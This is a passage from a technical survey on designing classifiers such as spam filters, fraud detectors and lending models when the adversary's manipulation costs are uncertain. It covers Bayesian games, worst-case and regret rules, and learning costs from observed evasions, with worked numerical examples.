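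Many Bayesian classifiers put probability distributions only on their own parameters, not on anything about the adversary. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) presents attacks that can manipulate such classifiers' predictions and even their reported uncertainty. A defender choosing a product should therefore check whether its probabilities cover the adversary or only the model's parameters.

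Outside classification, *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) uses adversarial risk analysis to route a convoy through a city during an insurgency. The planner is unsure what type of opponent it faces and updates its beliefs along the way. Planning this way had an advantage in simulations, though the opponent in the model knows all the payoffs and costs perfectly.

### If the probabilities are wrong

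The most obvious objection is that the defender's distribution over the adversary's costs is as unjustified as the single estimate it replaced. Nobody has data on how often adding a word costs a spammer 2 cents, and expressing a guess as a distribution can make it look more scientific than it is.

The defender can partly answer this by finding a break-even probability, as with prices. In the worked example, blocking is the better choice if 100 + 2,000 × A exceeds 500, that is, if A exceeds 20%. The defender estimated 30%, so blocking would still be better if that estimate were almost 10 percentage points too high. The exact costs matter even less, because the spammer makes the same choice at 1 cent as at 5 cents.

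The decision is more sensitive to errors in the estimated costs if blocking a legitimate email is twice as harmful as delivering spam. The defender should then block the message only if A exceeds 45%, so a defender who estimates 30% should deliver it. But if the central cost is 5.5 cents instead of 7, adding the word is profitable in that case too, which raises A to 70%, and the defender should block the message. The defender should therefore first research the part of the cost distribution near the spammer's expected gain.

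A very wide distribution can also lead to a poor classifier. Naveiro and colleagues found that their filter let through more spam and blocked more legitimate email as they widened the distribution of q. The defender should instead repeat the analysis with several distributions that informed people might consider reasonable, sampling linked prices jointly, and report any distributions that change the decision.

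### When an average hides a ruinous case

Suppose the defender in the worked example gives the 2-cent cost a probability of only 10%. The expected number of spam messages with both words is then 100 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 300, which is less than 500, so the filter should deliver messages with both words.

This 10% could mean two different things. If one spammer in ten can add a word for 2 cents, about 300 of these messages will get through for every 10,000 emails. If all spammers face the same unknown cost, there is a 90% chance that 100 will get through and a 10% chance that 2,100 will. The average is about 300 in both cases, but a company might well tolerate the first and not the second.

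Defenders of averaging can reply that the measure of harm should reflect this. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, delivering the messages in the second situation causes an average harm of 0.9 × 100² + 0.1 × 2,100² = 450,000. Blocking them is better because it always affects 500 legitimate senders, which gives a harm of 500² = 250,000.

This reply is sound, but the rule used by Naveiro and colleagues can't put it into practice. It decides on one message at a time and assigns a fixed harm to each mistake, so it ignores the fact that a wrong cost estimate would cause thousands of mistakes together. A defender who worries about this has to evaluate the filter's policy for the whole stream of messages, or set a limit on the worst case. (The next section covers rules that protect against the worst case directly.)

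### What the spammer thinks the filter will do

In the worked example, the spammer expects the filter to deliver 60% of altered messages, but the defender's analysis leads to blocking all of them. A spammer who discovers this will stop adding "meeting". Most emails with both words will then be legitimate, so the defender should deliver them, which makes adding the word profitable again.

Each side can keep trying to anticipate the other, and each further step requires more guesses. Banks and colleagues call this level-k thinking. A level-0 spammer doesn't consider the filter's response, a level-1 defender plans for a level-0 spammer, a level-2 spammer plans for a level-1 defender, and so on. They cite research suggesting that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender has no more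 information and using a deliberately vague distribution there. In practice they stop almost immediately, by assuming that the spammer's estimate of the probability of being blocked is close to the defender's own probability that the message is spam.

Stopping early is reasonable for human adversaries who know little about the filter. It is much less convincing for an adversary who can send test messages, because they can measure how often the filter blocks each version of a message without reasoning about the defender. The defender then needs a policy that still works once the adversary has learned it.

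### Bayesian games

A Bayesian game ends the regress because its solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The adversary knows their own costs, but the defender knows only how likely each set of costs is.

The worked example has such an equilibrium. The filter blocks each message containing both words with probability 0.8. A spammer who adds "meeting" then expects to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents, so spammers with a cost of 2 cents are indifferent and the others don't add it. If two-thirds of the 2-cent spammers add the word, 20% of the 2,000 messages arrive altered. That makes 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones with both words, so the defender is indifferent between blocking and allowing them.

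Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, derive a general formula for the blocking probability. Suppose an attacker of type i would earn Uᵢ from a given input if the filter missed it and lose Dᵢ if the filter caught it. To leave this attacker with an expected profit of no more than Gᵢ, the filter has to block the input with a probability of at least

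(Uᵢ − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ + Dᵢ).

The filter uses the highest such probability across all types, or zero if they are all negative. The 2-cent spammer earns 8 cents from a missed message and loses 2 cents on a blocked one, so the filter must block with probability (8 − 0)/(8 + 2) = 80% to leave no profit, as above. For the 7-cent spammer, 30% is enough.

The defender therefore only has to choose one number, Gᵢ, for each type of attacker, however many possible messages there are. Roussillon and Loiseau also prove that this policy gives the defender the best average result it can guarantee whatever the attackers do. But they assume that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, apart from the cost of false alarms. Fraud isn't zero-sum, so this part of their result may not apply to it exactly.

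Bayesian games with uncertain adversaries began earlier in regression, where a model predicts a number. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) let the defender put a distribution on the parameters of the adversary's goal, and worked out when the game has exactly one equilibrium. They compared the resulting strategy with ordinary regression, a worst-case strategy and the strategy from a game with a known adversary.

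Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, repeated this kind of test on Spambase with a new algorithm. Their adversary tries to move the model's predictions towards chosen targets, at a cost based on the squared size of each change to the data. A private weight sets how much the adversary cares about each prediction compared with that cost, so a high weight has the same effect as a low cost.

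Guo and colleagues varied the distribution of these weights and compared four models on ten random splits of the data. Ordinary regression and a model that treated the average weight as certain had relatively low errors when the weights varied little, but both failed when the weights varied a lot. The new algorithm had lower errors than the other three, including the one that Großhans and colleagues had proposed. A defender can therefore use a single best guess when the range of costs is narrow, but should use the whole distribution when the range is wide. Here too, the true weights came from the distribution that the defender had assumed.

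Banks and colleagues object that a Bayesian game still requires a form of common knowledge. The adversary has to know the defender's distribution, and the defender has to know that the adversary knows it. This is hard to believe when the adversary is a spammer who has never heard of the company's cost estimates. Adversarial risk analysis avoids this assumption, but it requires the defender to guess the adversary's beliefs directly.

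### The computing time

Simulating the adversary for every incoming message is slow. Suppose an email contains 10 of the 54 words, and the spammer could have added at most one of them. The email has 11 possible originals, each with about 45 possible attacks, so 1,000 draws for each original require about 500,000 evaluations. If the spammer could have added up to two words, the total is about 60 million.

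Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation by checking only a random sample of the possible originals and stopping as soon as the answer was clear. When the filter checked half of the originals, it typically ran twice as fast, and its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.5%. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 84.1%, still above the 76.1% for naive Bayes. Dividing the calculations among 16 processor cores made the filter almost five times as fast.

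The amount of computation grows even faster in problems with more choices. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) considers a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among several targets. An exact solution takes over 1 million calculations for two targets and 10 quadrillion for five. The paper instead concentrates the simulations on the most promising decisions. In an example simple enough to check, this method quickly found the true optimum.

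The training method of Gallego and colleagues avoids the delay for each message, because the trained network classifies inputs in the ordinary way. But the defender has to retrain the network whenever the beliefs about the adversary change, whereas a filter that simulates attacks as each message arrives can use a new cost estimate immediately.

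## Training against a set of plausible cost functions

Averaging requires a probability for each possible cost function. Two other decision rules need only the uncertainty set. One limits the defender's error and the other limits the defender's regret.

### Two rules for choosing from a set

The worst-case rule chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, where

worst-case error of f = the highest E(f, c) for any cost function c in the set.

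The regret rule chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case regret, where

worst-case regret of f = the highest value, for any c in the set, of E(f, c) − [the lowest E(h, c) among all available classifiers h].

In the earlier threshold example, the adversary can lower a malicious score by up to s points. Suppose the defender knows only that s is either 0.5 or 1.5.

| Threshold | Error if s = 0.5 | Error if s = 1.5 | Average error | Worst-case regret |
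|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.6% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 2.7 points |
| 1.00 | 11.3% | 23.4% | 17.3% | 0.7 points |
| 0.75 | 13.3% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 2.8 points |

The worst-case rule gives a threshold of 0.75. The regret rule gives about 1.00, as does an average that treats the two values of s as equally likely. Moving from 1.00 to 0.75 lowers the error by 0.7 points if s is 1.5, but raises it by about 2 points if s is 0.5. If the defender thinks s is 90% likely to be 0.5, averaging raises the threshold to about 1.20. The other two rules don't use probabilities, so their thresholds stay the same.

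The worst-case rule is easy to apply when only the adversary changes inputs, because the worst case is then the adversary with the lowest costs and the highest budget. The defender can train against that adversary alone. Under the regret rule, the defender must also consider high costs, because an overcautious classifier needlessly loses the most accuracy when costs are high.

The regret rule doesn't always lead to a compromise. In the earlier choice between detectors P and Q, P had the lower average evasion rate under the defender's beliefs. But its worst-case evasion rate is 80% and its worst-case regret is 40 points, compared with 40% and 30 points for Q, so Q is the better choice under both rules. The defender could lower the worst-case regret to about 17 points by sending a random 43% of inputs to P and the rest to Q. This would fail if adversaries could resubmit a blocked attack until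 it reached the weaker detector.

Both rules also block the suspicious messages in the previous section's example, where all spammers faced the same unknown cost, even though delivering them causes fewer mistakes on average. Delivering them let through either 100 or 2,100 spam messages, while blocking them always affected 500 legitimate ones. The worst-case regret is therefore 1,600 mistakes for delivering and 400 for blocking.

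One weakness of the regret rule is that adding a detector it would not choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose detector A misses 10% of frauds if evasion is expensive and 50% if it is cheap, while detector B misses 25% and 30%. The worst-case regret is 20 points for A and 15 for B, so the rule chooses B. Adding detector C, which misses 2% if evasion is expensive and 70% if it is cheap, raises B's worst-case regret to 23 points and leaves A's at 20. The rule then switches to A, since C's own worst-case regret is 40 points. The worst-case rule chooses B with or without C.

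### When honest people respond too

In strategic classification, the worst cost function is not always the one with the lowest costs. In the earlier lending example, planning only for the lowest costs led to a threshold of 3.0 and an error of up to 15.7%. Both rules instead give a threshold of 2.5, which has an error of 9.1% whether applicants can raise their scores by 0.5 points or 1.5. The rules give the same threshold because the lowest achievable error is the same whatever the costs are.

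*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) applies the worst-case rule to training. Its method simulates how people would respond to the current classifier, measures the classifier's loss on the altered data, and adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. When the costs are uncertain, the method reduces the highest loss across the cost functions the defender considers possible.

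One experiment used artificial data with two features. The defender estimated the costs at 2, four times the true value of 0.5. Because the costs were quadratic, people could move twice as far as the defender expected. The uncertainty set ran from 0.3 to 3.7. A classifier trained on the estimate was 74% accurate, compared with 91% for one trained on the set and almost 100% for one trained on the true costs. Training on the set therefore recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one simple dataset, and the set contained the true costs.

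### An algorithm for linear classifiers

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld developed this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. It begins by replacing the error rate, which jumps as the classifier's weights change, with a loss that is easier to minimise. Let y be 1 for a good applicant and −1 for a bad one, and measure scores relative to the threshold. The loss for each person is

max(0, 1 − y × (score + reach)),

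where the reach is the most that anyone can raise their score, as defined earlier. Adding the reach to everyone's score works even though many people won't move, because the classifier accepts exactly those who could get to the threshold. The average loss is never lower than the error rate, so keeping the loss low also keeps the error low.

The next step is to find the worst cost function for the current weights. The costs affect the loss only through the reach, so this means searching over a single number, even when every feature has its own range of costs. A longer reach raises the loss for bad applicants and lowers it for good ones. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld sort the training examples and check the total loss at each reach where its slope changes. Checking only the shortest and longest reach is enough, because each person's loss is a convex function of the reach. The total is therefore convex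 too, and a convex function is highest at one end of a range.

This shortcut doesn't work for the error rate itself. If bad applicants need a reach of 1 to get in and good ones need a reach of 2, a classifier misclassifies everyone at a reach of 1.5 but only one group at 0.5 or 2.5. An evaluator who wants the worst-case error should therefore test values throughout the range.

The last step is to adjust the weights to lower the worst-case loss. Training could get stuck at a poor solution because the loss for good applicants isn't convex in the weights. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix this by adding a penalty of λ × reach, which discourages large weights on features with low prices. They call this dual norm regularisation, and prove that it makes the problem convex for any cost function if λ is at least q, the share of good applicants in the population. The usual penalty on the overall size of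 the weights would need a coefficient of at least q divided by the lowest price, which is 100 times as large if the lowest price is 0.01.

However, if λ is at least q, the penalty makes the method train for the lowest costs in the set alone. Lengthening the reach by one point raises the penalty by λ but can lower the average loss by at most q, since only good applicants benefit. The total therefore never falls as the reach grows, so the worst cost function in the set is always the one with the lowest costs. In the lending example, the method would choose a threshold of 3.0, the cautious guess that the uncertainty set was supposed to improve on.

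A defender who is only setting a threshold can leave out the penalty, since the loss is already convex in the threshold. To train the weights as well, the defender could use a smaller penalty, start training from several points, and keep the classifier with the lowest worst-case error. This doesn't guarantee the best solution, but it still accounts for both ends of the range.

The guarantee itself has the form

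worst-case error ≤ lowest achievable worst-case loss + a term that shrinks with 1/√T + a term that shrinks with 1/√n,

where T is the number of training steps, n is the number of training examples, and the loss includes the penalty. Making both four times as large halves the last two terms. The first term doesn't shrink, and if the set is so wide that every classifier has a high worst-case loss, the bound may say nothing useful.

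The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The classifier is linear, and people respond to it in the way that is best for them.
- The training examples show people's features before any manipulation.
- The defender knows u*, the largest total move that is worth making, or at least a range for it.
- The set contains a cost function that gives the same reach as the true one.

The defender can meet the last condition even if individual cost estimates are wrong, as long as some combination in the set has the right overall effect. The guarantee also holds if the true costs change over time, provided they stay within the set.

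A second version of the algorithm trains on small batches of data. It would normally have to consider a grid of cost functions, and ten cost parameters with ten possible values each would make 10 billion combinations. Since only the adversary's reach matters, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead use a single line of cost functions, from the lowest costs to the highest. They have not tested either version on data.

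### Regret when the budget is unknown

Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) applied both rules to an attacker with an unknown budget in *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*. The defender chooses how often to use each of eight cryptographic algorithms, subject to limits on computing time, memory and other resources. The attacker sees which algorithm is in use and picks the most profitable set of attacks against it within its budget.

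For each possible budget k, the researchers first calculate V(k), the best result the defender could achieve if the budget were known. They then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to

choose the probabilities p and the smallest number t such that V(k) − [the result of p at budget k] ≤ t for every possible k.

The number t is the worst-case regret. (One formula in the paper reverses the sign of the regret, but the linear program is correct.) The table gives each strategy's regret in units of the defender's utility.

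| Strategy | Budget 11 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 | Budget 25 or 30 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 11 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Best for 15 | 16.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Best for 20 | 16.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| Best for 25 or 30 | 26.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0 | 26.3 |
| Regret rule | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A bigger adversary budget never helps the defender, so the worst-case rule would plan for a budget of 30. This plan gives the defender a utility of 19.1 if the budget is 30, but only 43.9 out of a possible 70.2 if it is 11. The regret rule yields 3.3 less than this plan in the first case and 23 more in the second. The single guess with the smallest worst-case regret, 4.2, was the lowest budget, which a defender couldn't have known without calculating the table.

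The figures aren't a guide to choosing cryptography. The regret rule uses SHA-256 40% of the time, but SHA-256 is a hash function and can't encrypt a message. The model's cost function also has the wrong form. It measures an attack's cost by the logarithm of the number of operations, so an attack that takes 2^12 operations costs 12 and one that takes 2^13 costs 13. Running both takes about 2^13.6 operations, which should cost 13.6, but the model adds the logarithms to get 25 and so greatly overestimates the cost of combining attacks. The linear program needs only the error of each detector at each budget, so it would work equally well for a fraud team with a few candidate detectors and a few possible budgets.

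### Ranges for the attacker's payoffs

A profit-seeking adversary chooses the most profitable attack, so the defender also needs to know how the attacks rank. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) gives each of the attacker's payoffs a lowest and a highest value. The defender treats an attack as a candidate if its highest value exceeds the lowest value of every alternative, then assumes that the attacker will choose the candidate that does the most damage.

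In the earlier fraud example, the fraudster earned about $51 from a $60 payment and about $50 from a $200 payment. If the first profit could be from $49 to $53 and the second from $45 to $55, either attack could be the more profitable, so the bank should plan for the larger loss, $200. A third attack with a profit of $20 to $30 can't be the most profitable, so the bank can leave it out. This method is similar to the safety margin described earlier, except that each attack has its own margin.

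Kroer and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a defender uses two patrols to catch an intruder heading for one of three targets, and gets a payoff of 1 for a capture. They planned the patrols using ranges of different widths, then changed the value of each target to the intruder and recorded the defender's lowest payoff.

| Width of each range | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff, errors up to 1 | Errors up to 2 | Errors up to 3 |
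|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A defender who trusted the estimates expected a payoff of 0.84 but could get as little as 0.47. A range of width 4, which covers errors of up to 2 in either direction, guaranteed 0.67 and still achieved it when the errors reached 3. A range that is too narrow can be worse than none, as a range of width 2 was once the errors exceeded 1. A range that is far too wide also lowers the payoff, which fell to 0.50 at a width of 40.

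The method varies every payoff independently, so when prices are linked, the defender may prepare for a combination of payoffs that can't occur. If two attacks both use new payment cards, the defender can avoid this by calculating the difference between the attacks' profits at each possible card price.

### When the classifier changes later costs

So far, the set has been the same whichever classifier the defender chooses. In the university admissions model of Alhanouti and colleagues, the set depends on the first classifier, which the college chooses to minimise

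loss now + the highest later loss under any costs that the first classifier makes possible,

where the later loss assumes that the college will see the new costs and then choose the best second classifier.

The simulation uses published statistics on SAT scores and extracurricular activities to model applicants. The table shows results per 100 applicants in each period for a college that anticipates its effect on costs and for one that doesn't.

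| | First period: aware | First period: unaware | Second period: aware | Second period: unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 26.8 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulate | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |

The aware college makes about one more mistake in the first period and 16 fewer in the second, mostly because its first classifier leads to a smaller set of possible later costs, and those costs are higher.

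These results depend heavily on how the classifier affects costs. In the simulation, giving a feature more weight can make it cheaper to manipulate, as might happen if demand attracts more tutors. But in the real example that motivated the research, the price of test preparation fell when colleges gave tests less weight. A college that got the direction wrong could make later manipulation cheaper while trying to prevent it. The simulation didn't test this mistake, because it drew the later costs from the same sets that the aware college used for planning.

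The full problem is also slow to solve. An exhaustive search took nearly five hours. The approximation used for these results took about 12 seconds, but its average total loss was 24.5% above the minimum. Approximating only the second period took 15 seconds and reduced the gap to about 11%.

According to Alhanouti and colleagues, *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) instead models the demand for services that change people's features, and the classifier accounts for the price that the market will immediately settle on. This might suit fake accounts, whose prices can change within weeks, better than a model with separate periods. But the defender would need to know how supply and demand respond to the classifier, which is harder to estimate than a price.

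### Training for attacks stronger than the assumed ones

An uncertainty set helps only if the defender can describe what might happen. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask how a classifier trained against one set of attacks will perform against a larger, unknown set. Their answer uses the variation of a set of attacks, which is the largest distance between the network's outputs on any two versions of the same input that the set allows, averaged over all inputs.

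Dai and colleagues prove that moving from the assumed attacks to the true ones raises the loss by at most a constant times the variation over the true set. The defender can measure the variation only over the assumed set. The theory therefore needs a link between the two, called an expansion function, which guarantees that if the variation over the assumed set is small enough, the variation over the true set is small too.

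They show that such a link exists for a class of linear models when both sets limit the overall distance an input can move. For neural networks, they have only experimental evidence. They measured the variation of 315 saved models for each type of training attack and found that a straight line with a fairly gentle slope bounded the variation over the larger set.

The training method adds a penalty for variation:

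choose θ to minimise the average of [the highest loss within the assumed set + λ × the largest distance between outputs within that set].

The table shows the accuracy of two networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without this penalty. For the first, the assumed attack could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. For the second, it could change the whole image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. "Larger limit" means 12 for the first network and 1 for the second. Neither network had trained on spatial distortion, which shifts parts of the image.

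| Assumed attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Assumed limit | Larger limit | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% |
| Pixel changes up to 8 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% |
| Distance up to 0.5 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 0.8% |
| Distance up to 0.5 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% |

In the first case, the network lost about ten points of clean accuracy and gained under six points of robustness at the larger limit. This makes the penalty a poor choice for a defender whose only concern is that the budget may be higher. In the experiments by Teymourian and colleagues described earlier, training directly for a limit of 12 gave similar clean accuracy, 72.2%, and 37.3% accuracy under attack, although the comparison is rough because the training methods and attacks differ. The penalty is more attractive against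 a kind of attack the defender hasn't thought of. In the second case, it raised accuracy under spatial distortion by over 33 points and lowered clean accuracy by about three.

These results probably won't carry over to fraud detection when the defender has overlooked an action that fraudsters can take. Suppose the defender lists changes of device but forgets that fraudsters can buy aged accounts. No attack in the assumed set changes account age, so a classifier can put any weight on it without increasing the variation. No expansion function exists in this case, and the penalty doesn't reduce that weight. Image attacks are different because even a weak attack can change every pixel a little.

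### How wide to make the set

The threshold example shows how much accuracy the defender can lose by training against a wider set. The adversary has $15 to spend, and the defender knows that lowering the score by one point costs at most $30. The table shows the results when the true cost is $30 but the defender allows for lower costs.

| Lowest price in the set | Highest s | Worst-case rule: legitimate inputs flagged | Worst-case rule: error | Regret rule: error |
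|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.5 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| $15 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| $10 | 1.5 | 22.7% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| $7.50 | 2.0 | 30.9% | 16.6% | 11.9% |
| $6 | 2.5 | 40.1% | 20.7% | 12.2% |

Under the worst-case rule, allowing for a price of $6 nearly doubles the error, and the classifier flags 40% of legitimate inputs, but under the regret rule the error rises by less than two points. The regret rule gives up little protection if the price really is $6, with an error of 41.8% compared with 40.1% for the worst-case rule. A defender with a wide range of plausible prices and a threshold to set should therefore usually prefer the regret rule, unless the priority is to limit the highest possible loss.

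The low end of the range deserves the most research. Lowering the minimum price from $10 to $6 adds as much to the adversary's reach as lowering it from $30 to $10, because the reach depends on the reciprocal of the price.

When a set covers several prices, it can leave out likely cases while including nearly impossible ones. Suppose ten independent prices each have a one-in-ten chance of being below their recorded low value. The chance that all ten are within the set is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, the defender has to reduce each low value until the price has only about a 1% chance of falling below it. But the set then includes the case in which all ten prices are at these lows together, which is almost impossible for independent prices.

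The defender can leave out most of these unlikely combinations, because there is a 99% chance that no more than three of the ten prices are below their original low values. Within the set, any three prices can fall to their extreme lows while the others stay at or above their original low values. This works only if the prices are unrelated, since linked prices need a single range for the item they share.

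The width of the set matters only if it changes which classifier the defender chooses. If the same classifier is best whether the minimum price is $15 or $5, the defender loses nothing by using the wider set. If the best classifier changes, the defender should report both classifiers and the price at which one replaces the other, so that whoever bears the losses can decide.

### When the true costs are outside the set

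Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld don't say how their classifier performs if the true cost function is outside the set. They expect the guarantee to weaken gradually as the true cost function moves further from the set, at least under suitable smoothness conditions, but they leave this as an open question.

The threshold example behaves this way. A defender who allows for prices down to $10 and faces one of $7.50 gets an error of 31.4%, only half a percentage point above the best possible. But the patrol game shows that using a slightly too narrow set can be worse than using none, and actions that happen only once can cause a sudden failure. If a bank assumes that a payment card costs at least $12 and that fraudsters will spend at most $10, it chooses the card-reliant detector from the first section under either rule. That detector misses 10% of frauds, and it still does if the true price is $10.01,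 but it misses 60% if the price is $10.

A defender should test the chosen classifier at costs below the lowest in the set and budgets above the highest. If the error rises sharply just outside the set, the defender can widen the set to cover that region or choose a classifier that depends less on that cost.

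## Correcting the cost model from observed attacks

Once a classifier is in use, the defender can check the cost model against what adversaries do. An adversary who evades the classifier presumably expected the evasion to be worth its cost, while one who could have evaded it but didn't may have found evasion too expensive. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference. It can narrow a price range that market data and expert judgement have left wide.

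### Two observations and a price

Suppose a bank doesn't know what fraudsters pay for a usable card. When it blocks a $60 payment, fraudsters often buy a new card and try again. When it blocks a $20 payment, they give up, although a new card would have worked. At the central estimates given earlier, a payment is worth 30% of its amount to a fraudster. The retries then imply that a card costs at most 0.3 × $60 = $18, and the abandoned $20 payments imply that it costs at least 0.3 × $20 = $6.

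These bounds depend on the estimated gain. Under the low and high estimates, a payment could be worth from 12% to 72% of its amount, and the card could cost from $2.40 to $43.20. The bank can infer from behaviour only how a cost compares with a gain, so it needs an outside estimate of one to work out the other. The bounds also apply to the cost per payment, so a card used for ten $60 payments could cost up to $180.

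Observing which evasion attackers choose avoids the first problem. If fraudsters know that either a new card or an aged account would work, and they keep buying cards, then cards are probably cheaper for them, whatever the payment is worth.

An observed evasion is usually better evidence about an adversary's costs than the absence of one. Fraudsters may give up because they don't know that a new card would work. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study cautious people who know only a set of possible classifiers, and who change their features only if every classifier in the set would then accept them. Suppose a lender's threshold is 2, but applicants know only that it is between 2 and 3. An applicant with a score of 1.2, for whom acceptance is worth the cost of raising it by up to one point, could get in but doesn't try because 2.2 might not be enough. The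 lender would be wrong to infer that the applicant's costs are high.

The defender may also be unable to tell which inputs are genuine. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies health insurers, which can raise their payments by reporting extra diagnoses. A high rate of diagnoses could mean that exaggerating costs the insurer little or that its patients are ill. The data therefore give only a lower bound on the insurer's cost of exaggerating, found by assuming that every diagnosis is false.

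Ranking insurers by this bound can put them in the wrong order. In an example from the paper, one insurer has a cost parameter of 10 and reports a diagnosis for 10% of its patients when the true rate is 5%. Another has a parameter of 30 and reports 14% when the true rate is 12%. The lower bounds are 5 and 3.7, so the second insurer looks worse even though it is more honest. Chang and colleagues instead predict how often each insurer would report the diagnosis for the same patients. They prove that this gives the correct order of the costs, though not their size. The proof assumes that the insurers share the same form of cost function and that the recorded patient characteristics are truthful and explain the differences in health.

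### Learning over repeated deployments

A defender who can frequently change the classifier can learn from the response to each version. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, do this without estimating any costs. In each round, the defender deploys a linear spam filter and one message arrives. Spammers alter their messages in whatever way is best for them, while legitimate senders leave theirs unchanged. The defender sees the message as sent and then learns whether it was spam, but never sees the original message or the spammer's cost function, which can differ each round.

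The defender shifts the filter's weights slightly in a random direction and records the loss. Over many rounds, the defender learns which direction lowers the loss after spammers respond. For a legitimate message, the defender can calculate the direction exactly because the sender won't respond to the change.

The guarantee limits how far the total loss can exceed that of the best single filter in hindsight, allowing for how spammers would have responded to that filter. With d features and n rounds, this excess grows at most in proportion to √d × n^(3/4). The bound on the average excess per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

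The method also requires that doubling a change more than doubles its cost. Quadratic costs meet this condition, but a flat price per like or follower doesn't, and neither does a one-off purchase such as a payment card.

Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, need labels only at the start. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Collect a labelled sample before anyone has a reason to manipulate.
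2. List possible limits on how far people can move, from the smallest to the largest.
3. Deploy the best classifier for the middle limit.
4. Compare the new, unlabelled inputs with the original sample. If people moved further than the limit allows, discard it and all smaller ones. If they didn't, the classifier is already close to the best available, so discard the larger limits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining limits.

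With 100 possible limits, this takes about seven rounds. It works because each limit allows everything the smaller ones do. An unknown budget has this property, since a fraudster with $30 can buy anything that one with $10 can. Unknown relative prices don't have it, because if cards might be cheap and email domains expensive, or the reverse, neither case includes all the changes the other allows.

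This method assumes that people evade whenever they can, but not that they choose the lowest-cost evasion. If even one person could have evaded and didn't, the algorithm would rule out the true limit and the defender would overestimate the costs.

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) lets the limit on how far people can move their features differ from person to person. Suppose a lender has 1,024 candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and sees each applicant's original features before choosing a classifier. The lender calculates how far the applicant would have to move to be accepted by each candidate, and deploys the one with the median distance. If it wrongly rejects a good applicant, that person couldn't move far enough. The perfect classifier must therefore require a shorter move, so the lender discards every candidate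 that requires an equal or longer one. If it wrongly accepts a bad applicant, the perfect classifier must require a longer move, so the lender discards every candidate that requires an equal or shorter one. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so the lender makes at most 10 mistakes.

This result depends on what the lender can see. If the original features become visible only after the lender has chosen a classifier, the worst case is 1,023 mistakes, no better than trying the candidates one at a time. Learning is much faster if applicants arrive at random instead of in the worst possible order. A fraud team often sees only the altered input, although a fraudster who resubmits a blocked payment in a different form reveals both versions.

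Shao and colleagues also assume that the lender knows how to measure distance, and therefore knows the relative prices. Without this knowledge, the lender can again make almost as many mistakes as there are candidates, even if it sees everything else. This method and that of Lechner and colleagues are therefore better suited to correcting a wrong budget than wrong relative prices.

More recent work has mostly relaxed other assumptions. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) reduces the number of labels the learner has to request, but still assumes the learner knows the manipulation cost. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden classifier.

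### Fitting a model that may be wrong

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, accept that any model of how people respond will be partly wrong. In their method, the defender deploys a variety of classifiers, fits a response model to the results, and chooses the classifier with the lowest error under that model.

The model can be as simple as a single unknown budget. If everyone within reach of the threshold moves exactly to it, the share of people at the threshold equals the share who started within reach. Suppose scores originally followed N(0,1) and the threshold is 2. If 13.6% of people now have a score of almost exactly 2, they must have started between 1 and 2, so the budget is enough to raise a score by one point. But if only half of those within reach move, the share is 6.8%, and a defender who assumes they all moved will estimate that the budget raises a score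 by only 0.66 points.

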